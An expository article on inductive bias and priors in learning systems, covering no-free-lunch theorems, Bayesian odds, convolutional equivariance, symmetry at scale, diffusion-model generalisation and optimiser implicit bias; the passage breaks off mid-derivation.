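# Inductive bias and priors in learning systems: what they make a model learn, and what they do to reading and correcting it

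## What an inductive bias is and where it comes from

Machine learning builds programs that infer a rule from examples and apply it to new cases. However many examples a program has seen, many rules fit all of them but lead to different predictions about the next case, so something besides the data, called the program's inductive bias, must determine which rule it learns. This bias may come from the program's design, its training procedure, or what it learned earlier from other data, and it largely determines how a model behaves on cases its examples don't cover. It also matters to people who want to find out what a trained model has learned, or to change it. One worry about today's large models is that strong inductive biases make them harder to interpret and correct.

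The usual definition of inductive bias comes from Tom Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), which defines bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict agreement with the training examples. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrate the idea with blocks on a table. Suppose a learner's training examples are a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. If the learner prefers to describe blocks by size and colour, it concludes that small blue blocks are stable. If it can use only shape, it concludes that cubes are stable. Both rules fit both examples, but they give opposite predictions for a small blue sphere. Since the data favour neither rule, the prediction depends on which features someone chose for the learner.

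Mitchell proved that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorise its examples, as Ting (2025) recounts in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*. He did not regard bias as a defect to remove. The proof is easy to see on a small case, but the different meanings of "bias" need to be separated first.

### Other things people call bias

In everyday speech, a bias is a prejudice. The *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, in a way people usually consider unfair. A preference for short rules over long ones is not a prejudice against anyone, though it can contribute to one. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) surveys the meanings of the word and concludes that biases in building a model may worsen its social bias, reduce it, or leave it unchanged. *AI Biases as Asymmetries*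 (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) defines bias in all these senses as the violation of some relevant standard of symmetry. On that view, an inductive bias is unequal treatment of rules that fit the data equally well.

Statisticians use "bias" to mean the difference between the average value of an estimator and the quantity it estimates. Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, distinguish this from Mitchell's sense with the example of a learner that fits straight lines to a sine wave. If we fit a line to each of many training sets and average the lines, the result is still a straight line and can't follow the wave's curves. The inductive bias is the decision to fit lines, and the statistical bias is the systematic error that results, which would vanish if the true function were a line. Variance, the other part of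 the error, is how much the fitted function changes from one training set to another.

Dietterich and Kong also measured how the two senses of bias interact. They trained C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on a six-class problem whose true boundaries its trees could only approximate. It made 2,834 errors on average, of which 1,788 came from statistical bias and 1,046 from variance. They then strengthened its inductive bias by forcing it to build small trees. This made the learner more consistent, reducing errors from variance to 195, but errors from statistical bias rose to 4,281 and the total rose to 4,476.

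### A learner with no preferences

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes a small learning problem about bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or odourless, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind may be tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions from kinds of bowl to tasty or not tasty.

Suppose that the learner has tasted five of the eight. The three hot bowls among them (bright and reeking, bright and odourless, dull and odourless) were tasty, and the two cold, odourless ones were not. Each tasting rules out half of the functions that remain, so 256 shrinks to 8. On the three untasted bowls, those eight functions give these verdicts:

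| Untasted bowl | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, dull, reeking | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| cold, bright, reeking | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| cold, dull, reeking | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Function 4 is the rule "tasty if hot". Function 1, "tasty if hot or reeking", is also short and fits every tasting so far. In every row four functions give yes and four give no, so a learner that weights all eight equally has no reason to predict either. More data do not break the tie, because a sixth tasting leaves four functions, which split two and two on each remaining bowl, and a seventh leaves two, which disagree about the last. The learner can only memorise, in the sense that it can reproduce the results for the bowls it has tasted but has no basis for predicting the others.

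A bias could restrict the learner to rules that look at no more than one property. Eight of the 256 rules qualify (always yes, always no, and for each property a rule and its opposite). Only "tasty if hot" fits the five tastings, so the learner now has a prediction for every untasted bowl. If the true rule is "tasty if hot or reeking", two of its three predictions are wrong.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

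In the 1990s David Wolpert generalized the tie in his no-free-lunch theorem. For problems with two possible answers, the theorem implies that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right, the same as guessing at random, when averaged over all possible functions, each counted as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a version small enough to check by hand, in which a learner predicts on each of three days whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 ways of predicting each day from the days before. Each of the 128 gets all three days right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories, and none right in one.

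The result applies even to cross-validation, a standard procedure that tests several learning methods on data held back from training and keeps the one that does best. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that keeping the worst method would work equally well, averaged over all functions.

The no-free-lunch result that all learners perform equally well on average depends on the assumption that all functions are equally likely. This is a strange assumption, because it implies that past cases carry no information about new ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under the uniform assumption, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that making this assumption is in effect assuming that learning is impossible,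 so it is unsurprising that all learners are then equal.

There is also evidence against the assumption that data are drawn uniformly at random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, start from the fact that nearly all random data resist compression. Of all bit strings of a given length, at most one in 1,024 has a description eleven bits shorter than itself. Real data are much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real tables and image collections, and for the images they could reject a uniform random draw with very high confidence.

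Wolpert does not dispute that the real world is non-uniform, and he denies ever having recommended assuming that it is uniform. He argues that non-uniformity does not by itself justify any particular learner, because the learner's bias has to match the way in which the world is non-uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that nobody has given a reason to accept a probability distribution over all possible problems in the first place. They keep a weaker claim that needs no such distribution: for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another learner does well. That is enough to show that every learner has a bias, and that the bias can be wrong.

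Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems share so much structure that a single broad bias towards compressible answers works for many of them. This runs against the common use of the no free lunch theorem as a reason to tailor a learner to each problem. Their argument seems right, but a bias that suits many problems can still fail on a particular one.

### Hard limits and soft preferences

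The oatmeal learner with one-property rules had a hard bias. Its hypothesis class, the set of functions it could represent, left out "tasty if hot or reeking", so it could not have learned that rule from any number of bowls. A soft bias leaves the function in the class but makes the learner slow to arrive at it. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) illustrates both with a spam filter. A designer can force the filter to use only weighted sums of word frequencies, which is a hard bias, or make it prefer simple decision rules, which is a soft bias.

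A soft preference may simply be the order in which a program searches its hypotheses. Dietterich and Kong describe many decision-tree programs as searching small trees before large ones and stopping when a small one fits. Large trees are in the hypothesis class, but the program seldom reaches them.

The preference can also be an explicit penalty. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, takes a polynomial with terms up to a high power of x and adds to its error a cost of the form

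$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. If γ is 2, a given coefficient costs 16,384 times as much on the fifteenth power as on the first. When the data lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves pass through them, but the line is cheapest and wins. When the data bend, the higher terms come in as far as the improvement in fit pays for them. Wilson compared such a polynomial of order 15 with an ordinary one of order 15 and with one of order 2, on three problems and over a range of sample sizes. The penalised version was as good as the others or better throughout.

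Wilson takes this as a case against hard limits, and argues that a model should be able to represent anything but have preferences. The argument is persuasive for accuracy. But a hard limit has one advantage for people who have to rely on the model, because it makes some behaviour impossible whatever the data were, while a soft preference only makes that behaviour unlikely.

### Priors, and what makes one strong

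A prior is an inductive bias expressed as preferences or probabilities over answers before the evidence at hand comes in. Usage varies, and *Why we need biased AI* (2022) notes that some writers treat "prior" and "inductive bias" as synonyms. The narrower sense is useful because it allows arithmetic. Bayes' rule for two competing rules is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one rule than under the other.

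A learner is comparing two rules about cold oatmeal. The familiar rule is that it is tasty 9 times in 100, and the rival is that it is tasty 90 times in 100. The learner starts with odds of 1000 to 1 in favor of the familiar rule. A tasty bowl is 10 times more likely under the rival, so if the bowls are independent, each tasty one divides those odds by 10. The odds are 100 to 1 after one tasty bowl, 10 to 1 after two, and 1 to 1 after three. After a fourth, they are 10 to 1 in favor of the rival.

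The same steps look abrupt when expressed as probabilities. The probability of the familiar rule falls from 99.9% to 99.0%, then to 90.9%, 50% and 9.1%. Each contrary bowl changes the odds by the same factor, but the first lowers the probability by only 0.9 percentage points, while the fourth lowers it by about 41.

So a prior is strong or weak only relative to the evidence. At a million to one, the learner would need six contrary bowls to reach even odds. At 1000 to 1, with each bowl only twice as likely under the rival, it would need ten. A hard limit is the extreme case, a prior probability of zero, which stays zero no matter what it is multiplied by. The strength of a prior also doesn't determine whether it is right. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes a badly chosen hypothesis whose inductive bias produces an "absurdly stubborn set of beliefs", and adds that whether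 a bias helps or hurts depends on what is true. Dietterich and Kong call a soft bias too strong when the learner prefers poorer answers even though good ones are available to it.

Priors also explain why a huge hypothesis class need not be dangerous. Wilson cites an old result for a learner whose possible functions each have a prior probability P, fixed before the data. If the learner's error rate on n independent examples is known, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new cases exceeds that figure by no more than

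$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, a function with prior probability one in a thousand has a margin of about 7 percentage points, and one with prior probability one in a million has a margin of about 9. The formula does not include the number of functions in the class.

In a neural network, such odds arise indirectly rather than being set by hand, because a prior over the model's adjustable numbers implies a prior over the functions they produce. Wilson illustrates this with a well-known textbook demonstration that polynomials of intermediate order explain data best. He attributes the result to a prior that gave every coefficient the same spread, and argues that a prior that shrinks the higher-order coefficients could have favoured an arbitrarily high order.

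### How a network learns, and where the biases enter

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant (also called a bias, in a different sense), and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input. A representation is the pattern of activations that encodes information about the input, and the architecture is the fixed arrangement of units and connections.

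The training objective is to reduce the loss, which measures the model's error. The standard method is gradient descent. It works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many times.

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when the token that actually follows had a low probability. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses broad data. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour, usually adjusting the same weights by the same method.

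Bias can enter at each of these points:

- The architecture settles which functions the network can represent and which it reaches easily, as when a convolutional network reuses one small filter across a whole image, so that shifting the image shifts the output (equivariance).
- The objective decides which mistakes cost anything, and with an added penalty it can also rank solutions that make the same mistakes.
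- The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends towards some of the equally good solutions over others, a preference that researchers call implicit bias.
- The initialisation sets the weights from which training starts, and a search by small steps may well end near its starting point.
- The data make some patterns common and others rare, and leave open any question on which they never vary.
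- Pretraining leaves behind weights that already encode expectations, which act as a prior on whatever the model learns next.

Designers put some of these biases in deliberately. Ting describes astronomers who build known physical symmetries into a network so that it can learn from few labelled observations. Other biases are accidental, and *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) observes that researchers do not fully understand all the biases in the architectures, optimisers and loss functions they use. No single bias accounts for what a network learns. Simplicity bias, the tendency to fit data with simple functions, is one of many, according to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023).

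### Reading a model and correcting it

Reading a model means working out what its activations represent and what rule it has learned for mapping inputs to outputs. Researchers can test the model on carefully chosen inputs or look inside it. The simplest tool for looking inside is a linear probe. For example, a researcher records a network's activations on many sentences, labels each sentence as past or present tense, and trains a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label. If the sum predicts well on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't show that the network uses the information. The probe is itself a learner with a narrow hypothesis class, so when it fails, the information may still be present in some other form.

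A developer can correct a deployed model by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights. Other methods leave the weights unchanged, such as putting instructions or examples in the prompt, or steering the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations as it runs.

The odds arithmetic describes some of this quite well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treated examples in the prompt as evidence and steering as a change of prior. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers typical of a certain personality, and measured how often it went on to answer in the same way. As examples were added, its behaviour changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and steering changed how many examples the shift took. Their formula predicted the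 model's probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98. Unlike in the oatmeal case, later examples counted for less than earlier ones. The experiments did not involve fine-tuning, and a good fit to behaviour does not show that the network computes odds internally.

Still, the arithmetic shows how reading and correcting depend on each other. After two contrary bowls, the oatmeal learner's odds have fallen a hundredfold, but it still favours the same rule. Someone who checks only which rule it favours will think the correction has failed, and would need to see the rule's probability to notice that it has dropped from 99.9% to 90.9%. After four bowls, the correction appears to have worked, but two equally strong pieces of evidence for the old rule would return the odds to 10 to 1 in that rule's favour. Someone who knew the starting odds could have predicted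 all of this before serving the first bowl.

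## Convolutional networks and the assumptions built into their architecture

The architecture is the easiest source of a network's bias to examine, because someone chose it and wrote it down before training began. The best-known example is the convolutional network, for many years the standard design for image recognition. It builds in two assumptions about images. The first, locality, is that a small patch of pixels is enough to detect a useful feature, such as an edge. The second, weight sharing, is that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting everywhere, with the same weights.

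### How a convolution works

A convolutional layer slides a filter, which is a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies every pixel under the filter by the corresponding weight, then adds the products and a constant to get one output number. Ting writes this as

$$y_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} w_{mn}\, x_{i+m,\,j+n} + b,$$

where $x$ is the input image, $y$ the output, $w_{mn}$ the filter's weights and $b$ the constant. Both assumptions are visible in the formula. The sum runs over only a few values of $m$ and $n$, so each output depends on a small patch. The weights carry no index for the position $(i, j)$, so they are the same everywhere.

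A filter with the two weights −1 and 1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Applied to the row of pixels 0 0 0 5 5 5 0 0, it gives 0 0 5 0 0 −5 0, which is nonzero only where the bright stripe begins and ends. If the stripe moves one pixel to the right, so does the response, and the output becomes 0 0 0 5 0 0 −5. We chose these weights by hand, but a real network learns its weights in training and has many filters in each layer.

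The two assumptions reduce the number of weights enormously. Suppose a layer turns a 32×32 colour image, with three numbers per pixel, into a 32×32 grid with 16 numbers at each position. That is 3,072 numbers in and 16,384 out. Leaving aside the constants, and treating the image's edges like its interior, the counts are:

| Connections | Weights per output number | Weights in the layer |
|---|---|---|
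| Every input to every output | 3,072 | 50,331,648 |
| 3×3 patches, separate weights at each position | 27 | 442,368 |
| 3×3 patches, weights shared across positions | 27 | 432 |

Locality cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 114, and sharing cuts it by a further factor of 1,024, the number of positions in the grid. A fully connected layer could represent everything the convolutional layer can, by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the rest. The convolutional layer has a much smaller hypothesis class, so its architecture imposes a hard bias.

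Sharing is also what makes the layer equivariant, so that its output moves with its input. Let $x'$ be a row of pixels $x$ moved $s$ places to the right, so that $x'_i = x_{i-s}$. Then

$$y'_i = \sum_m w_m\, x'_{i+m} + b = \sum_m w_m\, x_{i-s+m} + b = y_{i-s}.$$

The last step works only because the weights at positions $i$ and $i-s$ are the same. Small patches with separate weights at each position would therefore be local but not equivariant. Sharing the weights gives equivariance even if the filter is as large as the whole image, and so not local, provided it wraps around at the edges.

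Applying the same non-linear function at every position preserves equivariance, so a stack of convolutional layers is also equivariant. Each additional 3×3 layer widens the receptive field, the region of the input that can affect a given output, by two pixels in both height and width, so eight layers have a receptive field of 17×17. A network that only has to identify what an image contains can average over positions at the end, which makes its output invariant, meaning that it stays the same wherever the object is.

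In practice the equivariance is imperfect. Most networks surround the image with zeros so that the filter has something to multiply at the border, and those zeros carry information about where the border is. Convolution also doesn't cover every symmetry. Ting notes that a standard convolutional network has to learn each rotated version of a galaxy separately.

### Dropping the assumptions

Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, compare a convolutional network with a fully connected one on a number theory problem: predicting whether an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, has rank 0 or 1. The rank measures how plentiful the curve's rational solutions are. Each curve is represented by 1,229 numbers, one for each prime below 10,000. The two networks had almost the same number of parameters, 39,714 and 39,922, and were trained the same way. The fully connected network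 classified every training curve correctly and 99.13% of 3,468 held-out curves, making about 30 mistakes. The convolutional network classified 99.91% of the training curves correctly and 99.88% of the held-out ones, making about 4 mistakes on the latter.

The fully connected network lacks both locality and weight sharing, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. Both networks also nearly solve the task, and the tutorial treats the gap as a sign of the effect's direction rather than its size.

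The same tutorial plots how sensitive the convolutional network's output is to the input number at each prime. During training, this curve became smooth and concentrated on the small primes, where the two classes differ most on average. Howard and colleagues attribute the smoothness to weight sharing, but someone who did not know the architecture could easily have mistaken it for something the network had learned about elliptic curves.

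If the assumption is false for the data, the bias hurts performance. Ting gives the example of stellar spectra, which record a star's brightness at each wavelength. A dip at 5,000 ångströms has a different physical meaning from a dip of the same shape at 6,000, so a filter that treats all positions alike blends features that should stay separate. On such data, convolutional networks did worse than simple fully connected ones. Transformers, which can combine information from distant wavelengths, did better than both.

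Transformers are built around attention, an operation in which each part of the input draws on every other part in proportion to a learned measure of relevance. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and lets every patch attend to every other. It therefore has to learn from data that neighbouring patches tend to belong together. When trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, but when pretrained on collections of 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks of the time.

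A built-in preference should matter less as evidence accumulates. The convolutional network starts with a useful assumption and needs fewer examples, while the transformer needs more examples but can eventually learn the same regularity and exceptions to it. The vision transformer also makes assumptions, since it processes every patch with the same weights. Its flexibility requires more computation, because attention compares all pairs of positions. Howard and colleagues' tutorial therefore gave its transformer only the first 100 primes, and the model still reached 99.51%.

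### Whether built-in symmetry pays at scale

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued more generally that methods with built-in human knowledge of a problem tend to lose, in the long run, to general methods that use more computation. Protein structure prediction looked like another example. Rotating a protein does not change its shape, so a prediction should rotate with it. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2021) had this symmetry built into the module that produces the three-dimensional structure. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced that module with one that works directly on atom coordinates, has no built-in rotational symmetry, and learns from randomly rotated training examples.

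Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, cite AlphaFold 3 as an influential case in which the developers found no benefit from equivariance. AlphaFold 3 also differs from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways, including the range of molecules it handles. Its success therefore shows that a very good model can do without the built-in symmetry, but not how much the symmetry had helped.

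Brehmer and colleagues simulated solid objects falling and colliding, and trained two transformers to predict where the objects would be a moment later. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in three dimensions. The equivariant model had about half the error of the ordinary one at every amount of training computation they tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The ordinary model's error was inversely proportional to the 0.268th power of computation, so by that fit it would need about 13 times as much computation to match the equivariant model.

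This advantage may be smaller in practice. The budgets are theoretical operation counts, and two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant model ran inefficiently on the hardware. In the worst case, that would cancel most of the saving.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, measured training time as well as operations, on identical hardware. Their networks predicted the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million training examples. In each case error fell as a power of computation, but the power differed between architectures. The last column below converts each one into the fall in error from ten times as much computation:

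| Network | Geometric information it uses | Exponent | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, no built-in rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

The gap between these networks widens as computation grows, whether one measures computation in operations or hours. Brehmer and colleagues, by contrast, found a roughly constant advantage. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not rely on a network to learn such symmetries, especially at scale.

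Their data better support the narrower conclusion that a good part of the benefit probably comes from letting the network use more detailed geometric quantities, which symmetry constrains but does not by itself supply. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all equivariant architectures, yet most of the spread in the exponents is among these three. Going from no symmetry to the simplest symmetric network raises the exponent only from 0.142 to 0.173. Within eSEN, where every version respects rotation, allowing more detailed geometric quantities raised the exponent again.

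Both studies concern physical problems with exact, known symmetries, the most favourable setting for building symmetries into a model. Both are also small, and the largest compute budget in Brehmer and colleagues' experiments was about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 used. Within those limits, the results are evidence against the view that built-in assumptions matter only when data are scarce.

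### What data augmentation can replace

The usual alternative to building a symmetry into the architecture is data augmentation. The developer shifts, rotates or rescales the training examples, adjusts the correct answers to match, and trains an ordinary network on the results, so that it can learn the symmetry from the data.

Augmentation is a good substitute for built-in equivariance when data is scarce. Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one, fixing the amount of computation and varying the number of distinct training examples. Augmentation made the ordinary transformer as accurate as the equivariant one when the training set was small and the model went through it thousands of times. When the training set was so large that the model saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer remained more accurate.

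Data augmentation is a poorer substitute for a built-in constraint when computation is scarce. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of their data for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and stopped following its power law. With augmentation, it returned to its earlier exponent of about 0.14, so eSEN's lead kept growing. They also added a term to the training objective that penalised errors on five rotated copies of each example. This multiplied the computation per example by six and left the exponent for computation unchanged. Averaging predictions over several rotations of a new molecule lowered the error by a constant factor, but the benefit levelled off after a few rotations. They tested only one kind of penalty, and others might do better.

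A network trained on augmented data also learns a symmetry only approximately, and the symmetry may not hold for inputs unlike its training data. Howard and colleagues built a graph network whose output cannot depend on how the nodes are numbered. When they renumbered a test graph, the output did not change at all. The architecture guarantees this for any graph and any setting of the weights, so users can know it without testing the network.

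Some symmetries are hard to build in exactly, because the data have them only approximately. Enlarging an image, for example, requires estimating values between the original pixels. *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data* (2023) reports on networks that outline brain tumours in scans, scored by the overlap between the predicted and true regions. A network with built-in scale symmetry and no augmentation scored 0.882, against 0.846 for an ordinary network with augmentation, though the spread around both figures exceeded 0.1. Augmentation also helped the scale-equivariant network, partly by making it less sensitive to the errors that resizing introduces.

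### Why an ideal image generator would only copy

So far the architecture's assumptions have explained how accurate a network is. In image generation, they can also explain which particular images it produces.

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers shrink an image's pixel values towards zero and add random noise, in stages, until only noise is left. They train a network to estimate the original image from a noisy version. To generate a new image, a program starts from pure noise, moves it slightly towards the network's estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until none remains.

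The training objective penalises the squared error of the estimate. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the possible originals, each weighted by its probability given the noisy image. During training, the possible originals are simply the training images. If the noising process has multiplied an image by $a$ and added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the weight on training image $\varphi_k$ for a noisy image $x$ is

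$$W_k = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x - a\varphi_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert x - a\varphi_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with equal prior odds on every training image, and the ideal estimate is $\sum_k W_k \varphi_k$.

At high noise levels many training images have similar weights, and the estimate is a blurry average. As the noise falls, one image gets nearly all the weight. Suppose the squared distance from $x$ is 10 for one shrunken training image and 12 for another. With a noise variance of 0.5, the nearer image has about 7 times the weight of the other. With a variance of 0.1 and the same distances, it has about 22,000 times the weight. The program also moves $x$ towards the image with the most weight, which increases that weight further. The process ends at an exact copy of one training image.

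A diffusion model that achieved its training objective perfectly would therefore never produce anything new. Real models sometimes copy training images, but they mostly produce new ones. So something must keep them from the ideal solution, and their images are too sensible for the failure to be random.

### Images assembled from patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, propose that locality and equivariance keep convolutional diffusion models from copying their training images. They derive the best estimate a network can make under these constraints. It has the same form as the ideal estimate but compares patches instead of whole images.

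Under locality, the estimate for each pixel can depend only on the patch around it. Each pixel therefore has its own set of weights over the training images, and two distant pixels can settle on different ones. Under equivariance, the calculation at a pixel has no access to the pixel's position, so the comparison has to include training patches from every position. The constraints have quite different effects alone and together:

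| Constraint on the network | What the best possible denoiser generates |
|---|---|
| None | Exact copies of training images |
| Equivariance only | Training images, possibly shifted |
| Locality only | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Locality and equivariance | Mosaics of training patches from any position |

Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. An unconstrained denoiser would generate only those two. A denoiser limited to 3×3 patches can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, and they alone allow about 4.9 million different images at 32×32 pixels if the image wraps around at the edges.

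They then tested the formula on trained networks of two convolutional designs, a ResNet and a U-Net, using four collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. The formula and the network started from the same random noise, so they could compare each pair of outputs directly. They measured the match with r², which is 1 if the formula accounts for all the variation in the network's output and 0 if it accounts for none. In the detailed results, the median r² for the best-fitting version of the formula ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the eight combinations of network and dataset. The abstract's figures, 0.94 to 0.96, are for the better network on each dataset.

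The formula's patch size comes from the trained networks, and everything else in it comes from the training images and the two assumptions. Kamb and Ganguli found that the networks use large patches early in the process, when the image is mostly noise, and small ones near the end, so they set the formula's patch size to match. They didn't have to interpret the networks' individual units or activations.

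Here a strong prior makes a model easier to understand, because people know what the prior is and can write it down. The formula gives the weight of each training patch in each pixel, so where it matches the network, it also indicates which patches parts of the output came from. It also explains some errors. The networks trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the formula produced the same mistakes from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so different parts of the image turn into legs without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to let information travel further in the late steps, and more pictures of trousers would probably not help.

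The formula also predicts the effect of changing the architecture. Padding with zeros marks the border, so patches at the edge of a new image resemble only patches from the edges of training images. When Kamb and Ganguli removed the border by wrapping the images around instead, both the formula and the trained network produced digits that looked more like a continuous texture.

Knowing the architecture was not always enough to know the prior. On faces, the formula with locality alone fitted the U-Net's outputs better than the one with both constraints, even though the network's wiring might suggest that it treats all positions away from the edge alike. The U-Net's receptive field can cover the whole image, so the network can work out each pixel's position from the zeros at the border, which is useful in a collection where eyes and mouths always appear in about the same place. The ResNet's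 receptive field was at most 17×17 in a 32×32 image, so it could not do this near the centre, and the formula with both constraints fitted its outputs well.

The fit is weaker for networks with attention, which violates locality. For a U-Net with attention layers, trained on the everyday objects, the median r² over 100 images was 0.77. The formula for exact copying scored 0.48 on the same images, so the patch account still explains a good deal. In many cases, the network appeared to have made a recognisable object out of the mosaic that the formula predicted. Larger image generators commonly rely on attention, but Kamb and Ganguli leave a quantitative account of it to future work. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), which builds on their formula, cautiously describes it as "a potential mechanism".

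### Explanations that credit training

The patch account assumes that training brings a network close to the best solution its architecture allows. On a rival view, developers stop training long before that point, so a model that could copy its training images hasn't had time to learn to. Marion and Wu (2026), reviewing the evidence in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, report that Bonnaire and colleagues and Favero and colleagues independently found in 2025 that the training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training images. With a large enough collection, copying would not begin within any realistic amount of training.

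Marion and Wu checked this with U-Nets trained on between 2,048 and 16,384 small photographs. When they divided training time by the number of photographs, the learning curves before copying coincided, as the rule predicts. A network trained on 2,048 photographs first produced varied new images of limited quality, then near-copies. Larger networks began copying sooner, but their best images before that point were better. Larger training steps also improved the best images made before copying began, which is one sign that the optimiser has an inductive bias of its own.

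These results count against architecture as a complete explanation. The same U-Net produced new images and then copies, so its architecture did not prevent copying. But the results do not refute the patch account. Marion and Wu kept the type of architecture fixed because fair comparisons between architectures are difficult, and their settings include attention, which the formula does not cover.

Marion and Wu regard the two explanations as complementary, since the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimiser selects among them. They consider it largely settled that early stopping keeps large models from copying, and argue that the harder question is what a model learns before copying begins. The patch formula already answers that question in detail for small convolutional networks.

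To test the two views against each other, someone could take a convolutional network with a small receptive field and no attention, and train it on a couple of thousand images for much longer than Marion and Wu's networks needed to start copying. The network should keep producing mosaics if the patch account is right, but begin to copy if a lack of training time is the whole explanation.

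## How the optimiser chooses among solutions that fit equally well

The larger training steps that improved Marion and Wu's images were one sign of implicit bias, which comes from the optimiser, not the objective. The main reason to study it, according to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), is that networks often generalise well without any explicit penalty on complicated solutions, so such penalties can't explain their success.

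### Three solutions to one equation

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is trained on one example, with input (1, 2) and answer 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit it exactly, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). Let $e = w_1 + 2w_2 - 5$ be the error and $e^2/2$ the loss. The slope of the loss is $e$ with respect to $w_1$ and $2e$ with respect to $w_2$.

Gradient descent from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1 goes to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and so on. The slopes are always in the ratio 1 to 2, so the weights have the form $(c, 2c)$. They fit when $c + 4c = 5$, so $c = 1$ and the weights are (1, 2). The path meets the line of solutions at a right angle, so (1, 2) is the solution nearest to zero and has the smallest sum of squares.

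Now write each weight as a square, $w_1 = u_1^2$ and $w_2 = u_2^2$, and run gradient descent on the $u$'s. The slopes become $2u_1e$ and $4u_2e$. With very small steps, $u_2$ therefore grows at twice the percentage rate of $u_1$, and by the time $u_1$ has grown by a factor $k$, $u_2$ has grown by $k^2$. If both weights start at a small value $\varepsilon$, then

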